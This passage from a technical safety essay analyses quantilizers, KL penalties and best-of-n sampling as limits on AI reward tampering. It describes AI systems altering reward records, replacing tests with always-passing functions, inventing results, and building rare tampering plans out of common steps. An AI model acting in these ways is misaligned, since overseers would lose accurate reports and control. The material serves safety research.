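This claim applies only to takeover, not to petty interventions. People falsify records often enough that a quantilizer with such a small q might only falsify records.

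Cohen's main concern is that nobody has an exact copy of the person being imitated. A learned imitator predicts what that person would do, and a good predictor is rarely certain when the situation is even slightly new. It might assign almost all the probability to one action but still give a one-in-a-million chance to each of several others, which the evidence doesn't support but doesn't rule out either.

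If q is one in a trillion, each of these actions alone has a million times the probability needed to fill the top fraction. The quantilizer therefore takes whichever has the highest expected reward, even if no person would take it. Cohen says that in this case "you're not really quantilizing anymore, you're really just optimizing".

The p/q bound still holds in this case, but p is now the probability that the imitator intervenes, not the probability that the human does. If p is one in a million and q is one in a trillion, p/q is a million, so the bound gives no limit. With the same p and q = 0.01, the chance of an intervention is at most one in 10,000. The argument therefore rules out extremely small values of q but leaves room for modest ones, provided that the imitator's small probabilities of separate interventions do not add up to a large p. A thousand such interventions at one in a million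 each would raise the bound to 10% at q = 0.01.

Ordinary training does little to remove these doubts, because it barely penalizes an imitator for giving a small probability to something a person never does. If the imitator gives tampering a 0.1% chance and the person never tampers, the penalty is only about 0.001 nats per example. By contrast, the penalty has no limit when the imitator gives zero probability to something the person then does.

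### Why more data may not help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They study agents that maximize reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of an imitator. This divergence is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of each action's likelihood ratio. A quantilizer's likelihood ratios never exceed 1/q, so its divergence is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

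The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the person's behaviour. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, halving the weight for each extra bit, and then adjusts the weights to fit the data. Suppose that an event E happens for the first time. For any reward level v below the best achievable, there is then a policy whose expected reward is above v and whose divergence from the imitator satisfies:

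KL < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's objective, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. With Δ for the sum in brackets, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take any model of the person that the imitator is considering. Write a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the person will follow the near-optimal policy.
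2. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 1/2<sup>Δ</sup> of the first one's.
3. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so no data from before E can change the ratio between their weights.
4. This holds for every model, so at least 1/2<sup>Δ</sup> of the imitator's total weight predicts the near-optimal policy once E has happened.

The same reasoning applies to quantilizers. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the near-optimal policy a probability of at least about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q below that probability would choose only near-optimal plans. If the only way to get near-maximal reward is to seize control of it, as Cohen expects for advanced agents, that quantilizer would intervene even if no person in the data had ever tampered with anything.

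Cohen and colleagues call d small, but it has to include the length of the code for a search procedure, which would probably take hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. A q of one in a trillion corresponds to only about 40 bits. The theorem therefore shows that the danger appears at some q, but not that a designer would choose such a q.

More worryingly, the amount of training data does not appear in the limit. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing how hard it is to describe something new in a person's latest month of life with how hard it was in their second month. They also point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented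 road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The agent may be far from the person even if the agent is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the person. Suppose the person never tampers, while the imitator and the agent both tamper once in a thousand decisions. The agent matches the imitator exactly, and the imitator predicts the person well by the usual training measure. But the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent does something the person never does.

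### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, in its base version, which only predicts text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral for the whole conversation.

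The agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern used up much of the budget, because Mixtral assigned it a low probability. But once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

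Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared the conversations in pairs. It judged the teacher's behaviour better in the original model's conversation than in the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and better than in the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. It also judged the original conversation more complex or unpredictable in 71% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 96% with the 20-nat agent. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not weaken the effect, as the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

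A budget of 10 nats is roughly comparable to a q of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations that Mixtral learned from. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator learned from. They did not count such conversations, so this is a judgement about the data.

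The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them, but silence is simple for a different reason. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into behaviour that the imitator would rarely start but that is easy to predict once started.

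### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". This requires an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person might take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed one. At each decision, it works as follows:

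1. Rank the possible models of the person by how probable they are given the data. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Draw an action using these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, so use the remaining probability to ask the person to choose instead.

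Suppose two models remain. One assigns 99.9% probability to honest work and 0.1% to tampering, and the other assigns 100% to honest work. The imitator works honestly with probability 99.9%, asks for help with probability 0.1%, and never tampers on its own. An ordinary imitator would average the two models and keep some chance of tampering.

As long as the true model of the person has not dropped out, the imitator never gives an action of its own more probability than the person does. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by its starting weight.

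An imitator that never gives an action more probability than the human does would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, because dividing its probabilities by q gives at most 1/q times the human probability. If the imitator's probabilities add up to less than q, the quantilizer can ask for help with the remaining probability. For example, if they add up to 0.004 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer acts 40% of the time and asks for help 60% of the time.

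Cohen and colleagues use a simulated travel agent, who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, to illustrate how often the imitator must ask for help. The imitator considered about half a million models and had an α of 10<sup>−14</sup>. At one point, the remaining models gave a particular recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, although the true probability was 22%. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of those steps, so the agent still handled about 4% of the requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

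The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this result. It limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, which forces requests for help to become rarer over time but allows them to continue forever. If all the models in the travel example start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. The simulation has only 32,768 steps, so the imitator could ask for help at every step without exceeding the limit.

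The method also needs a person on call indefinitely. One of the models must describe the person exactly, which is infeasible in many settings, according to the paper. Designers have to choose α by estimating how much weight this true model started with. If α is too small, the remaining models may disagree about everything, and the imitator will then only ask for help. If people in the demonstrations falsify records, the imitator can learn to do so too.

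Nobody yet knows how to run the full method on a large language model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of remaining models, but expresses reservations about doing this where mistakes could be catastrophic. For instance, if all of them wrongly gave tampering a 0.1% probability, taking the lowest probability would still leave tampering possible.

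### How many clean samples are enough?

Designers who cannot prove that p is low would have to measure it. If p is the true intervention probability, the chance that N independent samples contain no interventions is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N. To keep the chance of an intervention at or below r, p must be at most q × r, so the number of clean samples required is about:

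N = 3 / (q × r)

To keep the chance to 1% at q = 0.01, p must be at most one in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 clean samples. If each took ten minutes to check, the audit would take 5,000 hours. If one sample contained an intervention, the audit would need about 47,000 samples in total.

At q = 0.001, the same chance requires 300,000 clean samples. At q = one in a trillion, it requires 300 trillion, or a few thousand for every person who has ever lived. No record of human behaviour could be that long, so Cohen's hope for an exact copy of human behaviour has to rest on an argument about what people are able to do.

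These figures assume that auditors recognize every intervention. If they miss half, they need twice as many samples. If they never notice some kind of intervention, they can't estimate how common it is from any number of clean samples. This is especially serious for quantilizers because an intervention that fools the auditors may well fool the reward system too, and so rank near the top. Removing every detected intervention from the data would lower p but leave the ones that are hardest to catch.

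The samples must also come from the situations in which the agent will work. An imitator makes sampling easy, since it can produce 30,000 plans overnight. But finding no problems in its plans for familiar tasks is weak evidence about what it will do in the unprecedented situations that Cohen's theorem describes.

### Measured rates in language models

Developers train most current language models in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, much of it written by people. Fine-tuning on examples teaches it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for high-scoring answers, such as code that passes a set of tests. Only the pretrained model is a straightforward imitator, and several recent experiments have found much more cheating after reinforcement learning.

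The peer-reviewed paper *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but relied mainly on fine-tuning afterwards. Reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap, because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining.

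Only some of these exploits are reward interventions. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them, which is cheating but leaves the scoring intact. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped a machine learning task, invented plausible results and submitted them with an empty model file. This is closer to an intervention because it falsifies the record the checker reads.

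Other experiments compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning:

- *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) counted answers that were wrong but replaced the test function with one that always passes. This is a clear reward intervention. The rate was 0.0% before reinforcement learning and reached 49.8% afterwards.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task designed for studying reward hacking, then tested them on ordinary programming problems.
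- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only cheating can pass them. It compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that rewarded cheating.

| Source | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 0.6% (DeepSeek-V3) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | 0.0% | Up to 49.8% |
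| *Countdown-Code* | 3% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 38% |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ordinary training | Rare | 0.5% and 6.4% for two models |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cheating rewarded | Rare | 52% and 13% for the same two models |

The last two rows suggest that reinforcement learning increases cheating mostly when the training tasks let cheating succeed. On a second set of impossible tasks, ordinary training even lowered the rate of cheating for both models. But to rely on this, a developer would have to know that the training tasks had no exploitable flaws, and quantilizers are supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

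A model from before this stage is therefore the better candidate for a base distribution. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes the instruction-following models of late 2024 as the last generation before reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks became standard. Such models, or newer ones that have only gone through pretraining, have not been pushed towards high scores. They are also worse at difficult tasks, so u is lower and a quantilizer would need a smaller q to get the same quality of work.

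Even their measured rates would not support much selection. At a base rate of 0.6%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cheat in up to 6% of its runs, and one with q = 0.01 in up to 60%. The samples are also far too small to establish a low p. Thaman's percentages are consistent with one exploit for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 180 tasks each, counting every task in a chain separately. If each model was tested on 180 tasks, finding no exploits would still leave an upper bound on p of about 1.7%. A manual check of 50 runs that the automatic detector had passed found no missed exploits, but up to 6% of such runs could still contain one.

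Similar caution applies to the 0.0% in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces at least once. The original model, or a slightly altered version of it early in training, must therefore have given some probability to replacing the test function. A quantilizer with a small enough q could select the same behaviour from a model that had looked perfectly honest in testing.

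Designers can also lower p by removing opportunities to cheat. Simple changes to Thaman's test environment, such as blocking access to the answer file, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing task success, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, so a p measured on easy work may be too low for the difficult work designers most want an agent to do.

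## Does the guarantee survive many decisions?

The p/q guarantee covers one draw, so an agent that makes many separate decisions adds a small chance of an intervention each time. The problem is worse when the decisions are steps of a single plan, because an agent can build an extremely rare plan from common steps. Choosing the whole plan in one draw prevents this but gives up much of the benefit of selecting good actions.

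### Small chances add up

Suppose p is one in a million and q is 0.01, so the chance of intervention is at most one in 10,000 per decision. If the chance equals that limit and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one intervention in n decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>n</sup>. This is about 1% for 100 decisions, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000, so a system that made 10,000 decisions a day would probably intervene on its first day.

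The human workers' own risk grows too. At one in a million per decision, they have about a 1% chance of intervening at least once in 10,000 decisions. Repetition therefore doesn't make the quantilizer more than 1/q times as risky as the workers. But no choice of q can bring the risk below 1% here, since even at q = 1 the quantilizer only imitates the workers. To keep the quantilizer's risk to 1% at q = 0.01, the workers' risk per decision, p, would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this by audit would take about 300 million clean samples, compared with 30,000 if the 1% limit covered only a single decision.

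The harm depends on whether the operators can undo an intervention. If each intervention falsifies a single reading, about one reading in 10,000 is false. If the first success gives the agent permanent control of its reward, every later reading is false, and the average share of false readings over 10,000 decisions rises to about 37%. Regular checks would help against minor tampering, but an agent with lasting control has a strong incentive to block them.

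### A rare plan made of common steps

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers. Altering its reward record takes ten steps, such as looking up which machine stores the record and requesting access to it. Human workers have innocent reasons for each step and take it one time in ten when they have the opportunity. The chance that a worker takes all ten in order is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10 billion.

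An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 can multiply the probability of each step by up to ten, and so the probability of a ten-step plan by up to 10<sup>10</sup>. If the next step of the intervention always ranks first and fills the whole top tenth, the agent carries out the plan with certainty, even though each choice respects the 1/q limit.

| Base probability of each step | Whole plan under the base distribution | Most that step-by-step quantilizing allows | Most that one draw over whole plans allows |
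|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 0.1% | 100% | About 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 100% | 1 in a billion |
| 0.05 | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 0.1% | About 1 in a trillion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> |

Quantilizing each step separately still offers some protection against plans that need bizarre steps, but none against a plan in which every step has a base probability of at least q.

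Whether the agent reaches these maximums depends on how it ranks each step. If it expects to keep quantilizing towards the same long-term reward, it can reason backwards. After nine steps it would certainly take the tenth, so after eight it has reason to take the ninth, and so on back to the first. If it instead ranks each step as though a human worker would finish the job, it has much less reason to begin, because a worker would complete the remaining nine steps only one time in a billion. But a large enough false reading removes this protection. If altering the record produced a reading of a million, the first step would add 0.001 to the expected reward and the second would raise this to 0.01, which could easily outweigh the ordinary differences between steps.

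### What Taylor found about repeated choices

According to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, she found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She had already explained the difficulty in 2015 using an example with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward, and the base distribution is uniform.

Quantilizing each game separately at q = 1/8 gives two numbers that are each at least 0.875. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 gives two numbers that sum to at least 1.5. Suppose that all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the base distribution, so the separate draws incur 64 times the base distribution's expected cost, while the joint draw incurs only eight times. The separate draws have a higher average total reward, 1.875 compared with 1.667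 for the joint draw.

The problem disappears if cost is additive, meaning that the total is the sum of each decision's own cost. Each decision's expected cost is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, and the same bound holds for the total. Each decision could then be drawn separately, but Taylor warned that the assumption of additivity can fail badly.

Her example is an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base distribution chooses between the two with equal probability, so no rule can make any trade more than twice as likely. Under the additive assumption, no rule could then do more than twice the base distribution's harm. But another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. One sequence of trades would encode a hostile AI. An agent that aimed for this sequence could produce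 it every time, although random trading would essentially never do so.

Taylor did not think that quantilizing each trade separately would lead to this outcome. Her intuition was that separate draws are usually harmless, but her example shows that the additive assumption cannot be the reason, because the agent that spells out the code would also count as safe under it. She left open whether some intermediate assumption would justify separate draws and still rule out such an agent.

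### One draw over whole policies

The obvious remedy is to treat a whole policy as a single action. The agent ranks policies by expected total reward, draws one from the top fraction q of the base distribution over policies, and follows it to the end. The original proof then applies, with p now the chance that a worker intervenes at some point during the task. At q = 0.1, the probability of the ten-step intervention rises from one in 10 billion to at most one in a billion.

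Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading policies may be comparatively rare because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. That is a reason to quantilize once over whole policies, provided that most high-scoring policies don't pass through the same corrupt state. Quantilizing at each step can lose this advantage, because the sequence is rare but its individual steps are not.

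Drawing a whole policy once doesn't remove the risk from repeated decisions. If workers have a 1% chance of intervening somewhere in 10,000 decisions, then at q = 0.01 the upper bound on the drawn policy's chance of intervening is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Quantilizing over whole policies also selects far less strongly than quantilizing each decision. Suppose each decision has an honest reward spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, as in the thousand-plan example, and workers make each decision independently. Quantilizing each decision at q = 0.1 gives an average reward of 0.855. A single draw from the top tenth of policies gives an average of about 0.59 per decision if each policy covers ten decisions, and about 0.455 if it covers 10,000, barely above the workers' 0.45. Good and bad decisions nearly cancel out over many decisions, so even the top tenth of long policies are close to average.

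The single draw would need a q of about one in 1.4 billion to reach 0.855 over ten decisions. Much of the loss is therefore unavoidable under this guarantee. Workers who decide independently almost never make ten excellent decisions in a row, so a rule that stays close to their behaviour can't do so reliably either. The loss would be smaller if some workers were consistently good, because their policies would fill the top fraction.

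Choosing among whole policies also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies grows explosively with the length of the task. If q is modest, designers can sample policies from the base distribution and rank only those, but they still have to predict how each one would turn out over the whole task. Gillen hoped to split the choice of a policy into nearly independent parts and then correct the errors by rejection sampling, which randomly discards some of the generated policies so that the rest follow the intended distribution. He had not worked out how much such a split would weaken the guarantee.

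The agent also becomes less able to adapt. It can respond to new observations only in the ways its chosen policy already specifies. If it learns halfway through that its predictions were wrong, it cannot rank the options again without making another draw, and each new draw can multiply the likelihood ratio by another 1/q. An agent that started with q = 0.1 and redrew the rest of its plan three times could make some plans 10,000 times as likely as they were among workers. Designers could keep the overall limit at ten by using a larger q for each draw, but ten draws would require a q of about 0.79, so each draw would discard only the worst fifth of the options.

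### Quantilal control

In an April 2018 post listed in *Quantilization*, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different approach called quantilal control. It limits how much more time the agent can spend in any situation than human workers do, instead of limiting each action separately.

She uses a finite Markov decision process (MDP). As in the model with corrupt states, there are finitely many states, each with an observed reward. The agent has finitely many actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards usually count for less. Under geometric discounting, the reward at each step has λ times the weight of the reward at the step before, where λ is below 1.

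Kosoy assumes that hidden cost works the same way as reward. Each state has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and the cost of a policy is the discounted average of the penalties in the states it visits. The designers know only k, the average penalty under the workers' policy. This setup generalizes Taylor's case of independent games with additive costs, because in an MDP an action can also affect which states the agent reaches later.

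The quantilal policy is the one with the highest guaranteed reward when an adversary chooses the penalties. As in the proof for a single decision, the adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state that the agent has made most overrepresented. The guarantee is therefore:

average observed reward − k × (highest ratio of the agent's share of time in a state to the workers' share)

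The highest ratio replaces 1/q. Suppose k is 0.01 and there are three states: working at a desk (observed reward 0.5), working in a workshop (0.9), and sitting at a terminal with the reward record altered (1).

| Policy | Desk | Workshop | Altered record | Average observed reward | Highest ratio | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.58 | 1 | 0.57 |
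| Mostly workshop | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.82 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Always tampering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | −9 |

If the agent could divide its time between states freely, an ordinary quantilizer would give the best division. Usually it cannot, because it has to pass through some states to reach others, so the simple rule of keeping a top fraction does not apply.

Quantilal control handles the ten-step intervention well. Workers spend at most about one ten-billionth of their time with the record altered, so a policy that kept the record altered half the time would have a ratio of at least 5 billion. Even if k were only one in a million, that ratio would lower the policy's guarantee by 5,000. The agent can still take any of the ten steps as often as its work requires, as long as they don't lead to the altered record.

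### Why the agent needs no memory

Kosoy proves that there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning its choices depend only on the current state and the time. The search for the best policy would be intractable if it had to consider policies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

Any quantilal policy that uses its history has a counterpart that uses only the current state and time. In a given state at a given time, the counterpart takes each action with the same probability as the original, averaged over all the histories that lead there. Both policies start in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state at one step, they also do at the next, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. They therefore divide their time between the states in the same way, and the guarantee depends only on that division.

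With geometric discounting, a similar averaging over time makes the policy independent of time as well, leaving a fixed set of action probabilities for each state. Unlike a maximizer's best policy, this policy may have to choose actions randomly, because always taking the best action could make the agent visit some state far more often than the workers do.

Kosoy's follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), finds these probabilities with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which one maximizes a quantity subject to constraints without any products or powers of the unknowns. It works as follows:

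1. Let one unknown stand for the share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. All the shares are zero or more and add up to one.
2. Require the shares to be physically possible. The time spent in a state must match the chance of starting there plus the chance of arriving from other states, with the appropriate discounting.
3. Set the share to zero for any state that the workers never visit.
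4. Add one more unknown, V. For every other state, require V to be at most the average observed reward minus k times the agent's share of time there divided by the workers' share.
5. Make V as large as possible. In each state, the agent then takes each action in proportion to its share.

The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. For the 25-tile grid, which has 300 quadrillion policies, this program would need only 126 unknowns. So quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximization in a known MDP. The number of states can still be a problem, since a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states.

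### What quantilal control leaves out

The cost assumption rules out harm that depends on the order of events. In Taylor's share-trading example, the harm comes only from the sequence of trades. Designers could put the whole history of trades into the state, but that would create more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states.

Permanent interventions make k harder to keep small. Suppose workers have a one in a million chance per step of irreversibly altering the record. If discounting gives the agent an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the workers' policy spends about 1% of its discount-weighted time with an altered record. If the horizon is a million steps, it spends about half. Kosoy proves that the guaranteed reward approaches a limit as the horizon grows, provided that the workers' policy does not depend on time and k stays fixed. But k would grow with the horizon in this example. If an altered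 record has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, k is at least 0.01 at the shorter horizon and at least 0.5 at the longer one, where even plain imitation has a poor guarantee.

The method also requires the agent to know the transition probabilities and the workers' share of time in every state, and to see which state it is in. Kosoy planned to extend quantilal control to unknown MDPs, continuous states and partially observed worlds. *Quantilization* lists no later post by her, and the extension to unknown MDPs does not appear to have been published.

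An unknown environment is especially dangerous if it contains traps, which are mistakes that the agent can't reverse. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) addressed this problem by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor, and derived a limit on regret without assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start over. In 2018 she had proposed combining such an advisor with quantilization, using the advisor's behaviour as a base distribution that the agent would learn along the way. The advisor could then occasionally make a disastrous mistake, but the limit on regret would include a term for how often this happened, and would compare the agent with the best quantilal policy instead of the best policy overall.

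*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) goes further on traps. Its agent asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states. Under standard assumptions, in any MDP, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks for help less and less often. However, the agent is not a quantilizer, and a guarantee of high reward does not cover the case where the reward itself is false.

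Kosoy also used quantilization in later work on the "Hippocratic Principle" (described in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*), which requires an AI to first do no harm to its user's prospects. The agent quantilizes over short stretches of behaviour, with the user's own behaviour as the base distribution. It ranks each stretch by how likely the user, at the end of it, considers eventual success. In chess, for example, it would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Kosoy expects this to produce play well above the user's level, though below that of an unrestricted program. She presents quantilization here as proof that a safe strategy exists, not as the agent's design.

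A critic objected that an agent with a distant goal could approach it through a series of acceptable stretches, as in the ten-step intervention. Kosoy replied that the agent has no such goal, because in each stretch it aims only at the user's estimate when that stretch ends. This removes the incentive to plan across stretches, but it makes the agent rely heavily on the user's estimates. The p/q bound limits the chance that the agent corrupts an estimate within one stretch, but these chances add up over many stretches. The bound also gives no protection if the user's judgement deteriorates gradually, through changes that are each quite common in the user's own behaviour.

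## Do today's training and sampling methods give the same protection?

Best-of-n sampling gives almost the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not. A KL penalty limits a model's average distance from its starting behaviour, so a model can stay within that limit while making a rare intervention many thousands of times more likely. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence is stricter than a KL penalty but looser than a quantilizer.

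### Best-of-n sampling as a quantilizer

In best-of-n sampling, the base distribution D is the model that generates the n candidate outputs. Best-of-n can choose an output a only if a is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × D(a). It therefore makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under D, however wrong the scores are.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(a) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F<sup>−</sup>(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then:

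probability of choosing a = F(a)<sup>n</sup> − F<sup>−</sup>(a)<sup>n</sup>

When each output is rare, the likelihood ratio is close to n × F(a)<sup>n−1</sup>. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula for the continuous case. With n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top of the ranking, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 above the 90th percentile and 0 below it.

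If interventions rank first, best-of-n chooses one whenever at least one of the n draws is an intervention. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

| n | Matching q | Best-of-n, p = 0.001 | Quantilizer, p = 0.001 | Best-of-n, p = 0.01 | Quantilizer, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 63% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

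Best-of-n selects less strongly than a quantilizer in the table, where it looks slightly safer. Its output has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), while a quantilizer's is 1 − q/2. Best-of-99 and a quantilizer with q = 0.02 both average the 99th percentile, but best-of-99 can make a rare intervention 99 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make it only 50 times as likely. This agrees with a theorem by Taylor that no rule gets more observed reward than a quantilizer under the same limit on likelihood ratios.

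Best-of-n has the great advantage of needing only samples and scores, not an explicit base distribution. A sampled quantilizer is nearly as simple. Drawing 1,000 outputs and picking at random from the ten best keeps every likelihood ratio at or below 100, but it takes ten times as many samples as best-of-100.

Developers can easily lose the cap by applying best-of-n repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues discuss a blockwise version that picks the best of n continuations for each block of text, and report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller. But with four candidates for each of ten blocks, the limit on the likelihood ratio is 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately causes the same problem.

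Training on the chosen outputs has a similar effect. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on best-of-n outputs. If a developer repeated this for three rounds with n = 100, and each new model matched its best-of-100 teacher exactly, the limit would again be a million.

### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an output. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the original model. Cohen and colleagues showed how this can fail when the original model is an uncertain imitator of a person. The weakness described here would remain even if the original model imitated the person perfectly.

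Suppose that p is one in a million and the KL budget is 2 nats. To intervene as often as the budget allows, the agent should raise the total probability of intervention to some level α and leave the relative frequencies of all other actions unchanged. Its divergence is then:

KL = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

At α = 0.18, the first term is 0.18 × ln(180,000), or about 2.18, and the second is about −0.16. The sum is just over 2, so the budget permits about an 18% chance of intervention.

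A quantilizer's KL divergence can reach ln(1/q), so 2 nats corresponds to q = e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135. The bound p/q is then about 7 in a million.

The two figures differ so much because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. The agent has made the intervention 180,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 180,000 is only about 12, and it counts only in the 18% of cases where the agent intervenes. A quantilizer limits each likelihood ratio separately, so averaging can't offset a large one. With 10 nats, the smaller of the two budgets in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the KL limit would permit a 76% chance of intervention, compared with about 2% for a quantilizer.

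Whether training would produce such an agent depends on the size of the false reward. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × e<sup>r(a)/β</sup>, where r(a) is its observed reward. This is the Boltzmann rule weighted by the base distribution, and it is just as sensitive to very large rewards. The table compares three rules, all about 2 nats from the base distribution. Ordinary rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and p is one in a million.

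| Rule | False reading of 1 | False reading of 2 | Unlimited false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.135 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| Best-of-19 | 19 in a million | 19 in a million | 19 in a million |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | 190 in a million | 10% | 18% |

Developers could remove most of this difference by replacing each reward with its percentile in the base distribution before applying the penalty. No false reading could then exceed 1, and an agent 2 nats from the base distribution could make an intervention only about 20 times as likely as it is under that distribution. Best-of-n does something similar automatically. Its formula matches the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the percentile, which can never be above zero.

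### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a theorem about this weakness. It writes the observed reward as U = X + V, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When the observed reward is heavy-tailed, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

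The proof constructs them by raising the chance of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Such rewards are at least t, so this adds about c or more to the average. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 1 with two base distributions, a heavy-tailed one where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t<sup>3</sup> and a light-tailed one where it is e<sup>−t</sup>.
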